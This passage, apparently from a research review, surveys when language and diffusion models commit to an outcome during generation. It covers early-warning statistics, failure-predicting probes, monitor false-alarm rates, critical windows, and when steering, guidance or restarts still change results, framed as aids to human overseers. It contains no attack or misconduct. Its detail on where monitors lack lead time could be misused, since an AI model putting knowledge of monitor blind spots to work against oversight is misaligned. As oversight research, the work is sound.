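Thoria and colleagues expected that if a model commits early to a wrong approach, predictions should be most accurate using only an early portion of the text and get worse as more is included. If the model stays uncertain throughout, the full text should always predict best. The expected pattern appeared in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset, which is well above chance. They excluded some combinations where failures were very rare or very common, so the result may not extend to those.

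But the peak could also come from how the features are computed. They are averages and maxima over everything so far, so each new token dilutes the earlier ones. If hard problems make a model more uncertain while it chooses a method than while it does the arithmetic, a short prefix would predict failure best even if the model could still change its answer later. Researchers would have to resample from individual runs before and after the supposed commitment point to decide between these explanations.

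### Signals that are there from the start

Some reasoning models get stuck and never finish. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 competition problems, stopping each run at 10,000 tokens. The model finished 62 percent of the runs, and 90 percent of those had correct answers, compared with 7 percent of the unfinished runs.

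The researchers then tried to predict which runs would finish. At token 50, a probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used surface statistics. The surface classifier's AUC stayed between 0.533 and 0.595 at all nine checkpoints up to token 300. Its inputs included the standard deviation of the token entropy and its trend over time, which makes this the nearest existing test of a variance signal in a model's reasoning. But the classifier also used average entropy and repeated phrases, so the test does not isolate variance.

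The probe's advantage is uncertain too. It averaged 0.035 over the nine checkpoints, with a p-value of 0.063. In a separate search through all 28 layers at token 150, the best AUC was 0.608. Oladri and colleagues also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so 0.45 became 0.55. A probe with no information would then score about 0.53 on average if they applied this rule only to the final mean, and about 0.58 if they applied it to each of their five test groups.

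Even if the signal is real, it doesn't look like a warning of an approaching shift. The probe's AUC varied between 0.561 and 0.615 from token 50 to token 300 without rising, although the unfinished runs continued for thousands of tokens. The probe may have detected which problems were likely to cause trouble. An overseer could use that to decide which runs to watch, but not when to intervene.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, found a stronger signal even earlier, in the activations before the first generated token. These predicted how often a model would hallucinate on each prompt, with a correlation of 0.776. Of the 13 false-premise prompts that led to different outcomes when sampled repeatedly, 12 fell into the same cluster of activations. A monitor might therefore recognise a prompt that is likely to produce different outcomes. But these activations are the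 same in every run of a prompt, so they cannot show which runs will go wrong or when.

### A spike with no lead time

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied models around their first fabrication, meaning their first unsupported factual claim. It compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with a more reliable 14-billion-parameter version, the reference. At the fabrication, the smaller model's entropy and its disagreement with the reference rose together. Entropy fell halfway back within one token, while disagreement took three to five tokens to do the same.

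Someone monitoring entropy would therefore get a signal only as the model fabricates. A gate could still act before the fabricated token is sampled, but there would be no time to check the reasoning first. The quick return to normal is not evidence against critical slowing down, because it came after the shift. To test for slowing down, Chakrabarti would have had to measure how fast the model recovered from small disturbances before the shift.

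The signal was also weaker for later fabrications. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28 to 34 percent lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first. A monitor that relies on the model's own uncertainty may therefore miss many errors once the model has started to build on a false claim.

### A test with a fixed false-alarm rate

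The strictest test of advance warning so far used long conversations. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track changing quantities, such as budgets and warehouse stock, over 100 turns. With the full conversation in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 percent within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder.

Şenol set the alarm thresholds on conversations without a scheduled change. To count as an early warning, a signal had to raise an alarm before a detector that tracked accuracy did, stay within the permitted false-alarm rate, and do both in several models. None of the signals met this standard. The logical coherence of the replies fell much less than accuracy, and the similarity between repeated replies rose. Apparently, a model that no longer tracks the stock correctly can keep giving the same wrong figure,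 with reasoning that contains no contradiction.

The negative result is partly due to limited data. Şenol calculated that a single 100-turn conversation is long enough to reveal only very large drops. The main analysis also averaged each signal over 20 turns, so its first reading came at about the point where accuracy had already collapsed. Most importantly for the ecological hypothesis, the detectors tested for changes in each signal's average level, so autocorrelation and variance could have changed without triggering them.

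### Do mid-guesses count as flickering?

In ecology, a flickering system returns to a state it has already left. A model flickers in this sense if its forced answers go from 12 to 7, back to 12 and then to 7 for good. A model whose forced answers go from 7 to 8 to 12 has had two mid-guesses but has not flickered, because it never returned to an earlier answer.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning and counted how often they left an answer for at most three sentences and then returned to it. Across several Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, these flips averaged one to two per run on multiple-choice questions and three to six on numerical problems. There were almost none when the models had to choose a software tool.

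Brief reversals are therefore common, but it isn't clear that they warn of a lasting change, because a count per run doesn't show whether they become more frequent before one. Datta and colleagues treated them as noise, although an ecologist would study them as possible warning signs. To remove them, the researchers required a new answer to last several sentences, which reduced the number of changes on numerical problems from about eight to two.

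Mid-guesses without a reversal look more like stages of a calculation than random switching between two states. Scalena and colleagues found that the same mid-guess tended to appear at a similar relative position in different attempts at a problem, and random switching would not produce such regular timing.

Sampling noise can also look like flickering. Suppose the true probabilities of two competing answers never change, and a researcher estimates at 20 successive points which one is ahead. The table shows how many times the apparent leader would change on average if ties are broken at random.

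| True probability of the leading answer | 1 continuation per point | 30 continuations | 200 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 55% | 9.4 | 7.9 | 2.7 |

With 30 continuations per point, a smooth fall in the leading answer's share from 90 to 55 percent would look like the start of flickering. This pattern could still be useful as a sign that the lead had become small, but it would not be evidence of two stable states. Datta and colleagues avoided this problem on multiple-choice and numerical questions by recording the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. The flips they found may still come from near-ties, or from partial results like those in Dalton's addition problems.

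### Other reasons for autocorrelation to rise

Activations are autocorrelated for reasons unrelated to stability. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that the similarity between a model's activations at two positions fades more slowly with distance in deeper layers. In a small model they trained on an artificial language with a known hidden structure, features that stay active over long stretches of text explained 55 to 95 percent of the autocorrelation in one layer. In models trained on real text, removing such features lowered the autocorrelation.

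The autocorrelation could therefore rise during a run simply because the model has moved from several short steps to a long passage about one subject. Commitment might cause this shift, if the model spends the rest of its text explaining a single answer. The rise would then come after the commitment, but a wide rolling window could make that order hard to see.

Variance has a similar problem. In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted a model of switching regimes to the activations of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 997 mathematics problems. The regimes followed position in the text and token type, and had almost no relation to phases of reasoning. Variance could therefore change when the text moves from words to equations. The result also casts doubt on reading Carson and Reisizadeh's four regimes as phases of reasoning, although Carson and Reisizadeh studied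 whole sentences and different models.

### How long a window has to be

Short runs limit what any rolling statistic can show, because the standard error of an autocorrelation r from n steps, about √((1 − r²)/n), is large when n is small. Studies of early warning signals most often use windows of 50 points, according to *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), which looks for signs that students are about to give up practising mathematics. With 50 steps in each window, autocorrelations of 0.6 and 0.8 have standard errors of 0.11 and 0.08. The standard error of their difference is

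√(0.64/50 + 0.36/50) = 0.14.

The difference of 0.2 is 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. An observer would need about 196 steps in each window, or 392 before the commitment, to detect it four times out of five. A doubled variance is about as hard to detect with 50 steps, because neighbouring values in a strongly autocorrelated series contain much of the same information.

Many runs are too short for this. On the MATH-500 benchmark, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning averaged 306 tokens when it went straight to its final answer and 688 when it had mid-guesses. Scalena and colleagues found that this model usually reached its commitment boundary 43 to 68 percent of the way through, so even the longer runs would often commit before both windows were full. Counting in sentences instead of tokens would leave far fewer steps. Harder problems allow more steps because their runs are longer.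 The finished runs in the experiment by Oladri and colleagues averaged about 4,900 tokens.

Averaging over 100 independent runs reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.14 to 0.014. Researchers might therefore show that autocorrelation rises before commitment even if no monitor could use the rise in a single run. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) describes this problem in simulations, where autocorrelation rose on average before a shift but one path would have led to a wrong prediction.

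### How many alarms would be right

Suppose 20 percent of runs fail, and a monitor catches 60 percent of those but also flags 30 percent of the good runs. This is roughly what a monitor with an AUC of 0.7 can achieve. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Runs that succeed | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The monitor provides some information, since 33 percent of flagged runs fail, compared with 12.5 percent of unflagged runs. Whether acting on a flag helps depends on the intervention. Good runs outnumber failing ones two to one among those flagged, so an intervention that rescues 30 percent of the failing runs does more harm than good if it spoils over 15 percent of the good ones.

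Predicting when the model will commit is even harder, because few sentences come just before a boundary. In a run of 40 sentences with one boundary, only three sentences (7.5 percent) are within three sentences before it. If a signal appears at 60 percent of those sentences and 30 percent of the others, about one alarm in seven is correct.

### A direct test

A decisive experiment would first locate forks by resampling. Checking every fourth token of a 600-token run, with 200 continuations averaging 300 tokens each, would take 150 × 200 × 300 = 9 million tokens, or 1.8 billion for 200 runs. The researchers would then check every token around each large change. They should also use forced answers to find the commitment boundary, and analyse it separately because it may not be a fork.

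Each run with a fork should be compared with a run of the same question that has no fork, at the same position and in similar text. A run that continues with "profit" is not a valid control for one that continues with "loss", because both reached the same fork after the same text. Matching by question prevents the test from just detecting which questions are hard, and matching by text reduces the effects that Cagnetta and Acevedo and Gupta and Kumar describe.

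The researchers should choose the series and windows before looking at the results. They could use two windows of 200 tokens, with the second ending ten tokens before the fork so that it contains none of the shift. They could track token entropy or the position of the activations along a chosen direction, but the outcome probability is a poor choice because it doesn't return to a resting value. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that distances between the hidden states of single tokens are noisy and track meaning poorly, which is a reason to average over several tokens. But averaging in blocks of five would leave only 40 points in a 200-token window, so it would require longer runs.

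The test should look for falls as well as rises in variance and autocorrelation. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Watson, 2019) showed that both can fall before a shift if the valley around the current state becomes narrower and steeper.

The alarm threshold needs to account for repeated checks. If a monitor makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64 percent of runs without a fork. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) runs the whole monitoring procedure on simulated series without a transition and records the highest value in each. For language models, the threshold could be set using a separate set of runs without forks, so that only 5 percent of them ever exceed it.

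Measurements of lead time need a similar safeguard. *Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals* (2026) measures it from the first deviation larger than two standard deviations to the known tipping point. By that definition, a false alarm near the start of a run would count as an especially early warning. The researchers should report how many forks had an alarm 10 to 200 tokens beforehand, and how many matched runs had one in the same interval. They should make the same comparison for simple predictors such as current entropy and position in the text. If autocorrelation or variance gave no more warning than these predictors, an overseer would have no reason to calculate it.

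## What do diffusion models show about the window of commitment?

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image or text remains. To train one, researchers add noise to real examples and have a network estimate the clean version. Diffusion has a resting state and an outside condition, the noise level, that follows a fixed schedule and can destroy that state. Both are hard to find in ordinary text generation.

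### Two clusters and an unstable midpoint

Suppose each training example is a single number, +m half of the time and −m the other half. The noisy version is

x = θ · data + √(1 − θ²) · noise,

where the noise has variance 1. During generation, θ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished).

When x is near 0, the two values are about equally likely, so the network's best guess is close to 0 and generation pulls x back to the middle. As θ rises, the same small deviation becomes stronger evidence for one side. The best guess is m · tanh(θmx/(1 − θ²)), and putting it into the equation for generation shows that a small deviation shrinks at the rate

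k = 1/(1 − θ²) − 1/2 − θ²m²/(1 − θ²)².

The last term represents the push away from the middle. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) covers the case m = 1, in which k reaches zero at θ = √(√2 − 1), or about 0.644.

| θ | Recovery rate k at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.644 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 (unstable) |

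At θ = 0.7 there are two new stable points, at about ±0.70, and they move towards ±1 as the noise disappears. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the equation is symmetric but each run ends up on one side. It is a real loss of stability, so critical slowing down is possible here.

Raya and Ambrogioni argue that the final value depends almost entirely on the noise near the critical point. Earlier deviations fade because the midpoint is still stable, and later ones fade because each run returns to the nearer of the two new points. They tested one consequence on trained image models by skipping the early steps and feeding in pure noise in place of a partly formed image. As they skipped more steps, image quality stayed roughly constant up to a certain point and then dropped sharply. The early steps therefore contribute little, though the test does not show when any individual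 image became fixed.

The split is smooth only if the two sides are exactly balanced. If they are unequal, the split involves a jump, according to *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025). In the standard form of such an unbalanced split, the original resting point stays stable, so recovery need not slow to zero before a run settles.

### A noise level that changes too fast

The theory of slowing down also requires conditions to change much more slowly than the system recovers. In the time units used for k, θ grows by a factor of e every 2 units, and the recovery time 1/k is already 2 units at the start. The noise is also strong, moving x by about the distance from the midpoint to the data.

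As a result, the usual warning signs can be missing even though k falls to zero. A perfectly trained model reproduces, in reverse, the statistics of the process that added the noise. With m = 1, that process shrinks x by a fixed factor at each step and adds enough noise to keep its variance at 1. Across many runs, the variance is therefore 1 throughout, and the autocorrelation at an interval of 0.5 is always e^(−0.25), or 0.78. If m is very large, as for classes of images that differ in thousands of pixels, the variance and autocorrelation both rise, but they have reached only 1.5 and 0.84 when the midpoint becomes unstable.

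The theory works better when the change is slow and the noise is weak. Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, simulated a simple image model running 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal, with very little noise. At three speeds, the theory predicted that correlations between pixels would extend 9.0, 11.3 and 16.0 pixels at the critical point, and the simulations gave 9.0, 10.1 and 15.6. With noise 100 times stronger, the distance fell from 9.0 to 6.1 pixels, which the theory did not predict. Ambrogioni has not established that these predictions hold at normal speed.

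Ambrogioni also used the derivatives of trained image networks to measure how strongly they pull a disturbed image back. For patterns that span much of the image, the pull weakened around the noise level at which such patterns began to form. This is direct evidence that a trained generative model can lose stability before structure appears, but it does not show that the variance or autocorrelation of ordinary runs would have given a warning. In the larger network, EDM2, part of the weakening comes from the model's way of adding noise, which weakens every pull at high noise levels.

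### Speciation

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, extended the analysis to data with many dimensions. They call the point at which a run settles on a class, such as horses or cars, speciation, and they estimate its time t from

Λ · e^(−2t) = 1.

Here t counts backwards from the finished image, Λ is the variance of the data along the direction where they vary most, and e^(−2t) is the fraction of that variance that survives the noise. Speciation happens when the remaining signal is about as strong as the noise. Solving for t gives ½ ln Λ, which is 2.3 for Λ = 100 and 4.6 for Λ = 10,000. The more the classes differ, the earlier in generation a run settles into one of them.

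To check this, Biroli and colleagues copied a partly denoised state, let both copies continue with independent noise, and counted how often they ended in the same class. This is similar to resampling a language model's output from a prefix. In simulated data with two equal clusters, copies made at the start agreed half of the time, copies made at speciation agreed about 77.5 percent of the time, and copies made at the end always agreed. If every run favored one class equally strongly, 77.5 percent agreement would mean that each run had an 87 percent chance of ending in its favored class. Speciation therefore marks the middle of a transition, and some runs can still change class after it.

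The same criterion works for some discrete data. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) applied it to black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 8, with noise that flips pixels at random. The criterion predicted that generated images would separate into 1s and 8s with 294 of 500 steps left, which was close to where they did. Most text diffusion models hide words instead of replacing them at random, so the result may not apply to them.

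### Critical windows and reasoning failures

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, gave a more general account that also covers language models. They considered degrading a finished output, by adding noise to an image or cutting off the end of a text, and having the model complete it again. After slight degradation, the new version keeps a feature such as the final answer. After heavy degradation, the feature appears only about as often as it would in a fresh attempt. The critical window is the range of degradation between these two cases.

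The theorem depends on how much partial outputs that lead to different outcomes overlap. In one example, a model solving a problem steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak one. The window lasts on the order of 1/Δ² steps (100 for Δ = 0.1), however long the solution, because that is how many steps it takes to tell the modes apart. The derivation does not involve recovery from disturbances, so finding a critical window in a text is not evidence of critical slowing down.

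Li, Karan and Chen had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks. They cut each answer at several points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each cut. They counted a window wherever the probability of the original answer jumped by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On the MATH benchmark, a window appeared in 42.2 percent of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2 percent from Phi-3 and 16.6 percent from Qwen-2.5-7B.

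Answers with a window were less accurate than answers without one, for every model on every benchmark. The difference ranged from 3 to 73 percentage points, and was 41 points for Llama on MATH. In one example, the window fell on the step where the model first wrote the correct formula.

Windows are linked to errors partly because of how a window is defined. Suppose a model solves a question in 90 percent of attempts. In a correct attempt, the probability of the final answer starts at 90 percent, so it cannot jump by 50 points unless it first falls. In a wrong attempt, that probability starts at 10 percent or less and has to climb at least 90 points, possibly in one jump. Windows would therefore be more common in wrong answers even if they didn't cause the errors. The result shows that many wrong answers were avoidable until some point in the text, but not that intervening at that point would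 have corrected them.

### Guidance in the middle steps

The best-known evidence on timing comes from guidance, which does for a diffusion model roughly what activation steering does for a language model. In classifier-free guidance, the network makes one estimate of the clean image with the prompt, D(prompt), and one without it, D(no prompt). The next step uses

w · D(prompt) + (1 − w) · D(no prompt).

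A weight w of 1 means no guidance, and a higher weight exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) compared guidance at every step with guidance only in a middle range of noise levels. The comparison used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so a lower score is better.

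| Model | FID with guidance at every step | FID with guidance in an interval |
|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 |

The best result for EDM2-XXL used guidance at only 6 of 32 steps, with a weight of 2.0 instead of 1.2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues searched for the best weight and interval together, so the interval method had more settings to tune than constant guidance. When they halved or doubled the number of steps for EDM2-S, the benefit was still large and the best interval stayed the same.

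Later work supports a similar schedule. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that strong early guidance reduces variety across whole images, that strong late guidance makes details more alike, and that concentrating guidance in the middle improves results. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) also describes a method that weakens guidance near the start and end. But early guidance can matter for an image's structure. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), weaker early guidance left one region less developed, and later steps removed it, which changed the number of cups in the picture.

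These results don't directly show that an overseer should wait until the middle of a model's reasoning to intervene. Early guidance did harm by pushing the images for a prompt towards a few similar compositions, and FID worsens when images lack variety. Less variety may not matter to someone who wants one correct answer. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not measure whether the best interval coincided with a loss of stability.

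Ambrogioni tested that connection by applying a short pulse of guidance to EDM2 at either the estimated critical noise level or a random one, with 40 images per condition for each of ten classes. Pulses at the critical level produced images that matched the intended class better in almost every case. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) gives one reason to expect this result. In the idealised theory, a system at its critical point responds extremely strongly to small pushes. But Ambrogioni drew the random noise levels evenly from the whole range, so many of the random pulses probably came at high noise levels, where guidance helps little. A comparison with the best fixed interval would have been a harder test.

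### When text diffusion models no longer need guidance

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in any order, using the text on both sides. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) studied when one such model, LLaDA, stops needing guidance. They used 13 types of constraint, such as including certain words or expressing a given sentiment, with 200 prompts each. For each prompt, they switched guidance off at different points and let the model finish without it. They define the commitment horizon as the earliest tested point at which switching guidance off barely lowers the success rate, provided the same holds at every later point.

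The typical horizon came 16 to 42 percent of the way through, depending on the constraint. At that point, 70 percent of positions were still blank for the keyword tasks, 78 percent for length and 55 percent for sentiment. Switching guidance off at each prompt's horizon lowered success by at most 2.4 percentage points in any of the 13 types compared with full guidance, and for sentiment it raised success from 66.6 to 70.8 percent. Prompts without a safe point kept guidance to the end, which helped keep the losses small. These prompts made up 4 to 49 percent of the total in twelve types and all of it in the thirteenth.

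This horizon is the point where guidance stops adding value. The run may not be committed to an outcome by then, and can still have a substantial chance of failing.

Choosing when to switch off guidance separately for each prompt beat the best single switch-off point by 9.5 to 13.4 percentage points in three groups of tasks. But in a test where the model filled eight positions at a time, guiding for longer, up to a fixed point for each type of constraint, scored 11.6 points higher than timing each prompt separately. It also took more computation, about 75 network evaluations per text instead of 43.

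Early guidance also does not always help. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) recommends weak guidance early and stronger guidance in the middle and late steps. Its goal is a balanced range of outputs, while Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys count how often the text meets a constraint. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

### Reopening earlier choices

In its standard form, a masked diffusion model never changes a word it has written. *HiLo-RD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such model, LLaDA, sometimes writes part of its answer near the end of the response before it has filled in the reasoning. The researchers selected 155 problems that LLaDA got wrong with room for 512 tokens but right with room for 1,024. Briefly preventing it from filling the end of the shorter response corrected 43.2 percent of them, compared with 30.3 percent when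 the researchers disrupted the writing order in a different way at the same steps. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing the order at all. The selection also favoured problems that the model could solve.

Blanking out words that a diffusion model has already written can repair some errors. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys tried this in failed runs from 396 prompts, then continued the runs with guidance. When they blanked out three positions at the earlier of two points, success rose from 23 percent without blanking to between 37 and 41 percent, depending on how they chose the positions. Choosing the words in which the model had been least confident worked about as well as a method that needed roughly 100 times as much computation. The researchers already knew that these runs were failing, but an overseer would have to recognise that first.

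Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, trained models to revise their own words during generation. On school mathematics problems that a small model solved by writing Python programs, accuracy depended on when they allowed revision:

| When the model could revise | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 19.0% |
| At any time | 26.5% |
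| Once 60% of the positions were filled | 28.4% |
| Once 90% of the positions were filled | 30.6% |

In a separate measurement, waiting until 90 percent instead of 60 percent also reduced the average number of changed words per response from 4.47 to 2.13. One likely reason is that the model wrote the working part of the program late. Half of it was still missing 87 percent of the way through, so the model had little basis for judging its earlier choices. The comparison is between whole policies, so it does not isolate the effect of individual edits. Still, it is a counterexample to the idea that an intervention must come before commitment, at least in a model that can rewrite any part of its text.

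### What carries over to models that write one token at a time

Critical windows carry over, because cutting off a text and regenerating it works in the same way for both kinds of model. The martingale result does too, since Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys prove it for masked diffusion models without guidance. They also derive how much a small push at one step changes the probability of success:

change in success ≈ w · Cov(δ, q).

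Here w is the strength of the push, δ is how much it favours each possible next state, q is the chance of success from that state, and Cov is the covariance of δ and q under the model's usual probabilities. The formula also applies to a language model if the push changes the logits of the next token.

In the chair example, suppose a push favours "profit" by 1 and doesn't change the other words. The covariance is 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.60), or about 0.19, so a push of strength 0.1 raises the chance of a correct answer by about 2 percentage points. If the choice is instead between "so" and "therefore", and a correct answer is equally likely after either, the covariance is zero and the push doesn't change that chance. This supports concentrating interventions at forks, if the overseer can find them and knows which branch is better.

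Language models have no equivalent of a diffusion model's noise level, which follows a known schedule, so researchers can estimate a critical level from earlier runs and reuse it. In a language model, the position of a fork depends on the text the model happens to write. The loss of stability at the midpoint does not carry over to language models either, because it depends on the noise level.

The ability to revise carries over only partly. A language model can write "But wait" and correct itself, but the mistake stays in the text and can influence every later token. The closest equivalent to blanking out a word is to delete the text from that word onward and regenerate it, which also discards any correct work that came after the word.

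## How long can the outcome still be changed?

A model's commitment can be irreversible in three senses. The first is that the model will never change course by itself. The second is that a particular intervention, such as steering at a certain strength, no longer works. The third is that the model has already acted on the outside world, so intervening on the model cannot undo the result.

In the chair example, once the model has written "loss", only 8 percent of continuations reach the right answer without intervention. Steering might not help, but an overseer can restore the chance of a right answer to 60 percent by deleting "loss" and everything after it. The outcome becomes final only when an action has left the system, such as an email giving a customer the wrong figure, which deleting text cannot recall. Until then, the practical questions are which methods still work and how many resources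 they take.

### Steering before and after a fork

Zur and colleagues measured how steering loses its effect as the model writes its response. They built a steering vector for a chosen answer in the usual way, by comparing 500 runs of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that ended in that answer with 500 that did not. They did this at each token position and kept the vector that best separated the two groups in new runs. For the book-price question, the best vector came from token 200, near the end of the text, where the model had probably already written its answer. That vector classified about 80 percent of new runs correctly.

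They then returned to the original answer and steered from each of its tokens in turn, generating ten continuations each time and adding the vector at every new token. The score was the share of steered continuations that reached the chosen answer, minus the share expected to reach it without steering. If 90 percent reached it with steering and 60 percent were expected to without, the score was 30 percentage points.

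This score fell almost to zero at the word "loss" in the book-price question. The other three questions also had sharp shifts where the outcome distribution changed. The sudden drop at one word cannot be due to later starts leaving fewer tokens to steer, because that would produce a gradual decline.

The score also correlated with the unsteered probability of the chosen answer, at 0.57 for the book-price question and 0.64 on average over all four, with both quantities on logarithmic scales. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain, but an answer's probability does not measure the model's uncertainty. For example, a model undecided between two answers is very uncertain, yet it may give a third answer a probability of only 2 percent.

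The correlation could also arise if steering worked equally well throughout. Suppose it always multiplies the odds of the right answer by 8, where the odds are p/(1 − p). In the chair example, this would give:

| Steering starts | Right answer without steering | With steering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| before "loss" | 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| after "loss" | 8% | 41% | 33 points |
| one sentence later | 3% | 20% | 17 points |
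| just before the answer | 1% | 7% | 6 points |

When the answer's unsteered probability is very small, the score is about seven times that probability, so the two are almost perfectly correlated. The score then falls because the answer has become less likely, even though the push is as effective as before.

The explanation depends on how small the probability becomes after the fork. At 8 percent, this kind of steering would still work well, so a score near zero would mean that it had stopped working. At 1 percent, the score would be low whether or not steering still worked. Ten continuations are too few to distinguish these explanations, because an answer with a steered probability of 7 percent would be missing from about half of samples that size. With a few hundred continuations per token, researchers could compare how much steering changes the odds before and after the fork.

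For an overseer, the difference determines whether a stronger push is worth trying. If doubling the strength squares the multiplier, raising the probability of the right answer from 1 to 50 percent takes a little over twice the strength used in the table. But the strength can only be increased so far before the push ruins the output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed this limit in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* and tested their predictions on eleven models.

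The evidence also comes from only one small model and four questions on which its most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten attempts. On questions where a model nearly always gives the same answer, there may be no similar period when steering works.

A second experiment used a probe trained to estimate the outcome distribution from the activations, without resampling. On ten questions, the probe's average error was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with those of a different model processing the same text. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about its possible outcomes that is harder to get from the text alone. The test tokens were held out from training but apparently came from the same answers as the training tokens, so the result doesn't show that such a probe would work on a new question.

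### Recovering from a failed start

Models often recover without any steering. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took failed attempts at 131 mathematics problems, kept the first 10 to 90 percent of each attempt, and had the model continue 32 times from every cut. Every model they compared had solved each of these problems on some attempts and failed it on others.

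They also tested whether training can improve recovery. They collected a 1.5-billion-parameter model's rare failures on problems it almost always solved. They cut each failed attempt at a point from which about half of the continuations succeeded, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from there. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on ordinary problems of medium difficulty.

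| Model | From the beginning | After 30% of a failed attempt | After 30% of a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on failed starts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Nearly a third of the way through a failed attempt, the original model still had, on average, about three quarters of its initial chance of success. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers selected attempts that failed. The averages may also combine attempts that had already passed a tipping point with others that could still have succeeded.

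Training on failed starts made a failed start hurt less and a correct start help less, which shrank the gap between them from 32 to about 19 percentage points. How long the outcome can still be changed therefore depends partly on training, and a model that recovers better from its mistakes may also be more likely to abandon correct work.

By the same figures, restarting the original model 30 percent of the way through an attempt raises its success rate by 12 points if the attempt was one that failed and lowers it by 20 if it was one that succeeded. An overseer would therefore have to be about 63 percent sure that an attempt was failing before a restart raised the expected success rate, even ignoring the extra computation.

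### Changing course between layers

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers before it produces the next token. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) asked whether deeper layers can overturn what earlier layers have settled while the model is still computing a single token.

The main test used one rhyming poem and Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Jacopin suppressed the activation patterns for words that rhyme with "about" and added the pattern for "around" from layer 22 onwards. This raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 45.7 percent. Jacopin then added the pattern for "back" at layers 23 to 25, with up to twice the strength. The probability of "back" never exceeded 0.0014 percent, while the probability of "around" rose to 50.9 percent.

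Jacopin calls the commitment irrevocable, but the test is weak evidence for that. The push towards "around" continued in the layers where the correction was applied, so the two interventions were competing. The correction also added "back" without suppressing "around". In another test on this model, Jacopin found that adding a pattern shifted one key attention component 13 times less when its rival was not suppressed. No control run added "back" at those layers without the push towards "around", so the correction may have been too weak to work even without a commitment.

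Jacopin also points out that this attention component, in layer 21, did not respond to the correction. It could not have, because layer 21 runs before layers 23 to 25. And a word with a probability of about 50 percent is not a commitment in the usual sense, since the software would draw a different word about half the time.

A second experiment suggests why late interventions fail. In Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin replaced the activations at the words that identify the subject of a factual question with those from a question about another subject. Replacements in the first four layers changed 134 of 596 predictions, and those in the last four changed none. By the last four layers, the model may already have copied the information about the subject to the position where it writes the answer. If so, the late replacements failed because they were in the wrong place, and a change at the answer position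 might still have worked.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a reversal that worked. The researchers added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. In all fourteen cases, the subtraction removed the effect if it came early enough. It stopped working late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. Undoing an added vector is easier than correcting a model's own mistake, because the overseer knows exactly what to subtract.

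### Repairing only the final answer

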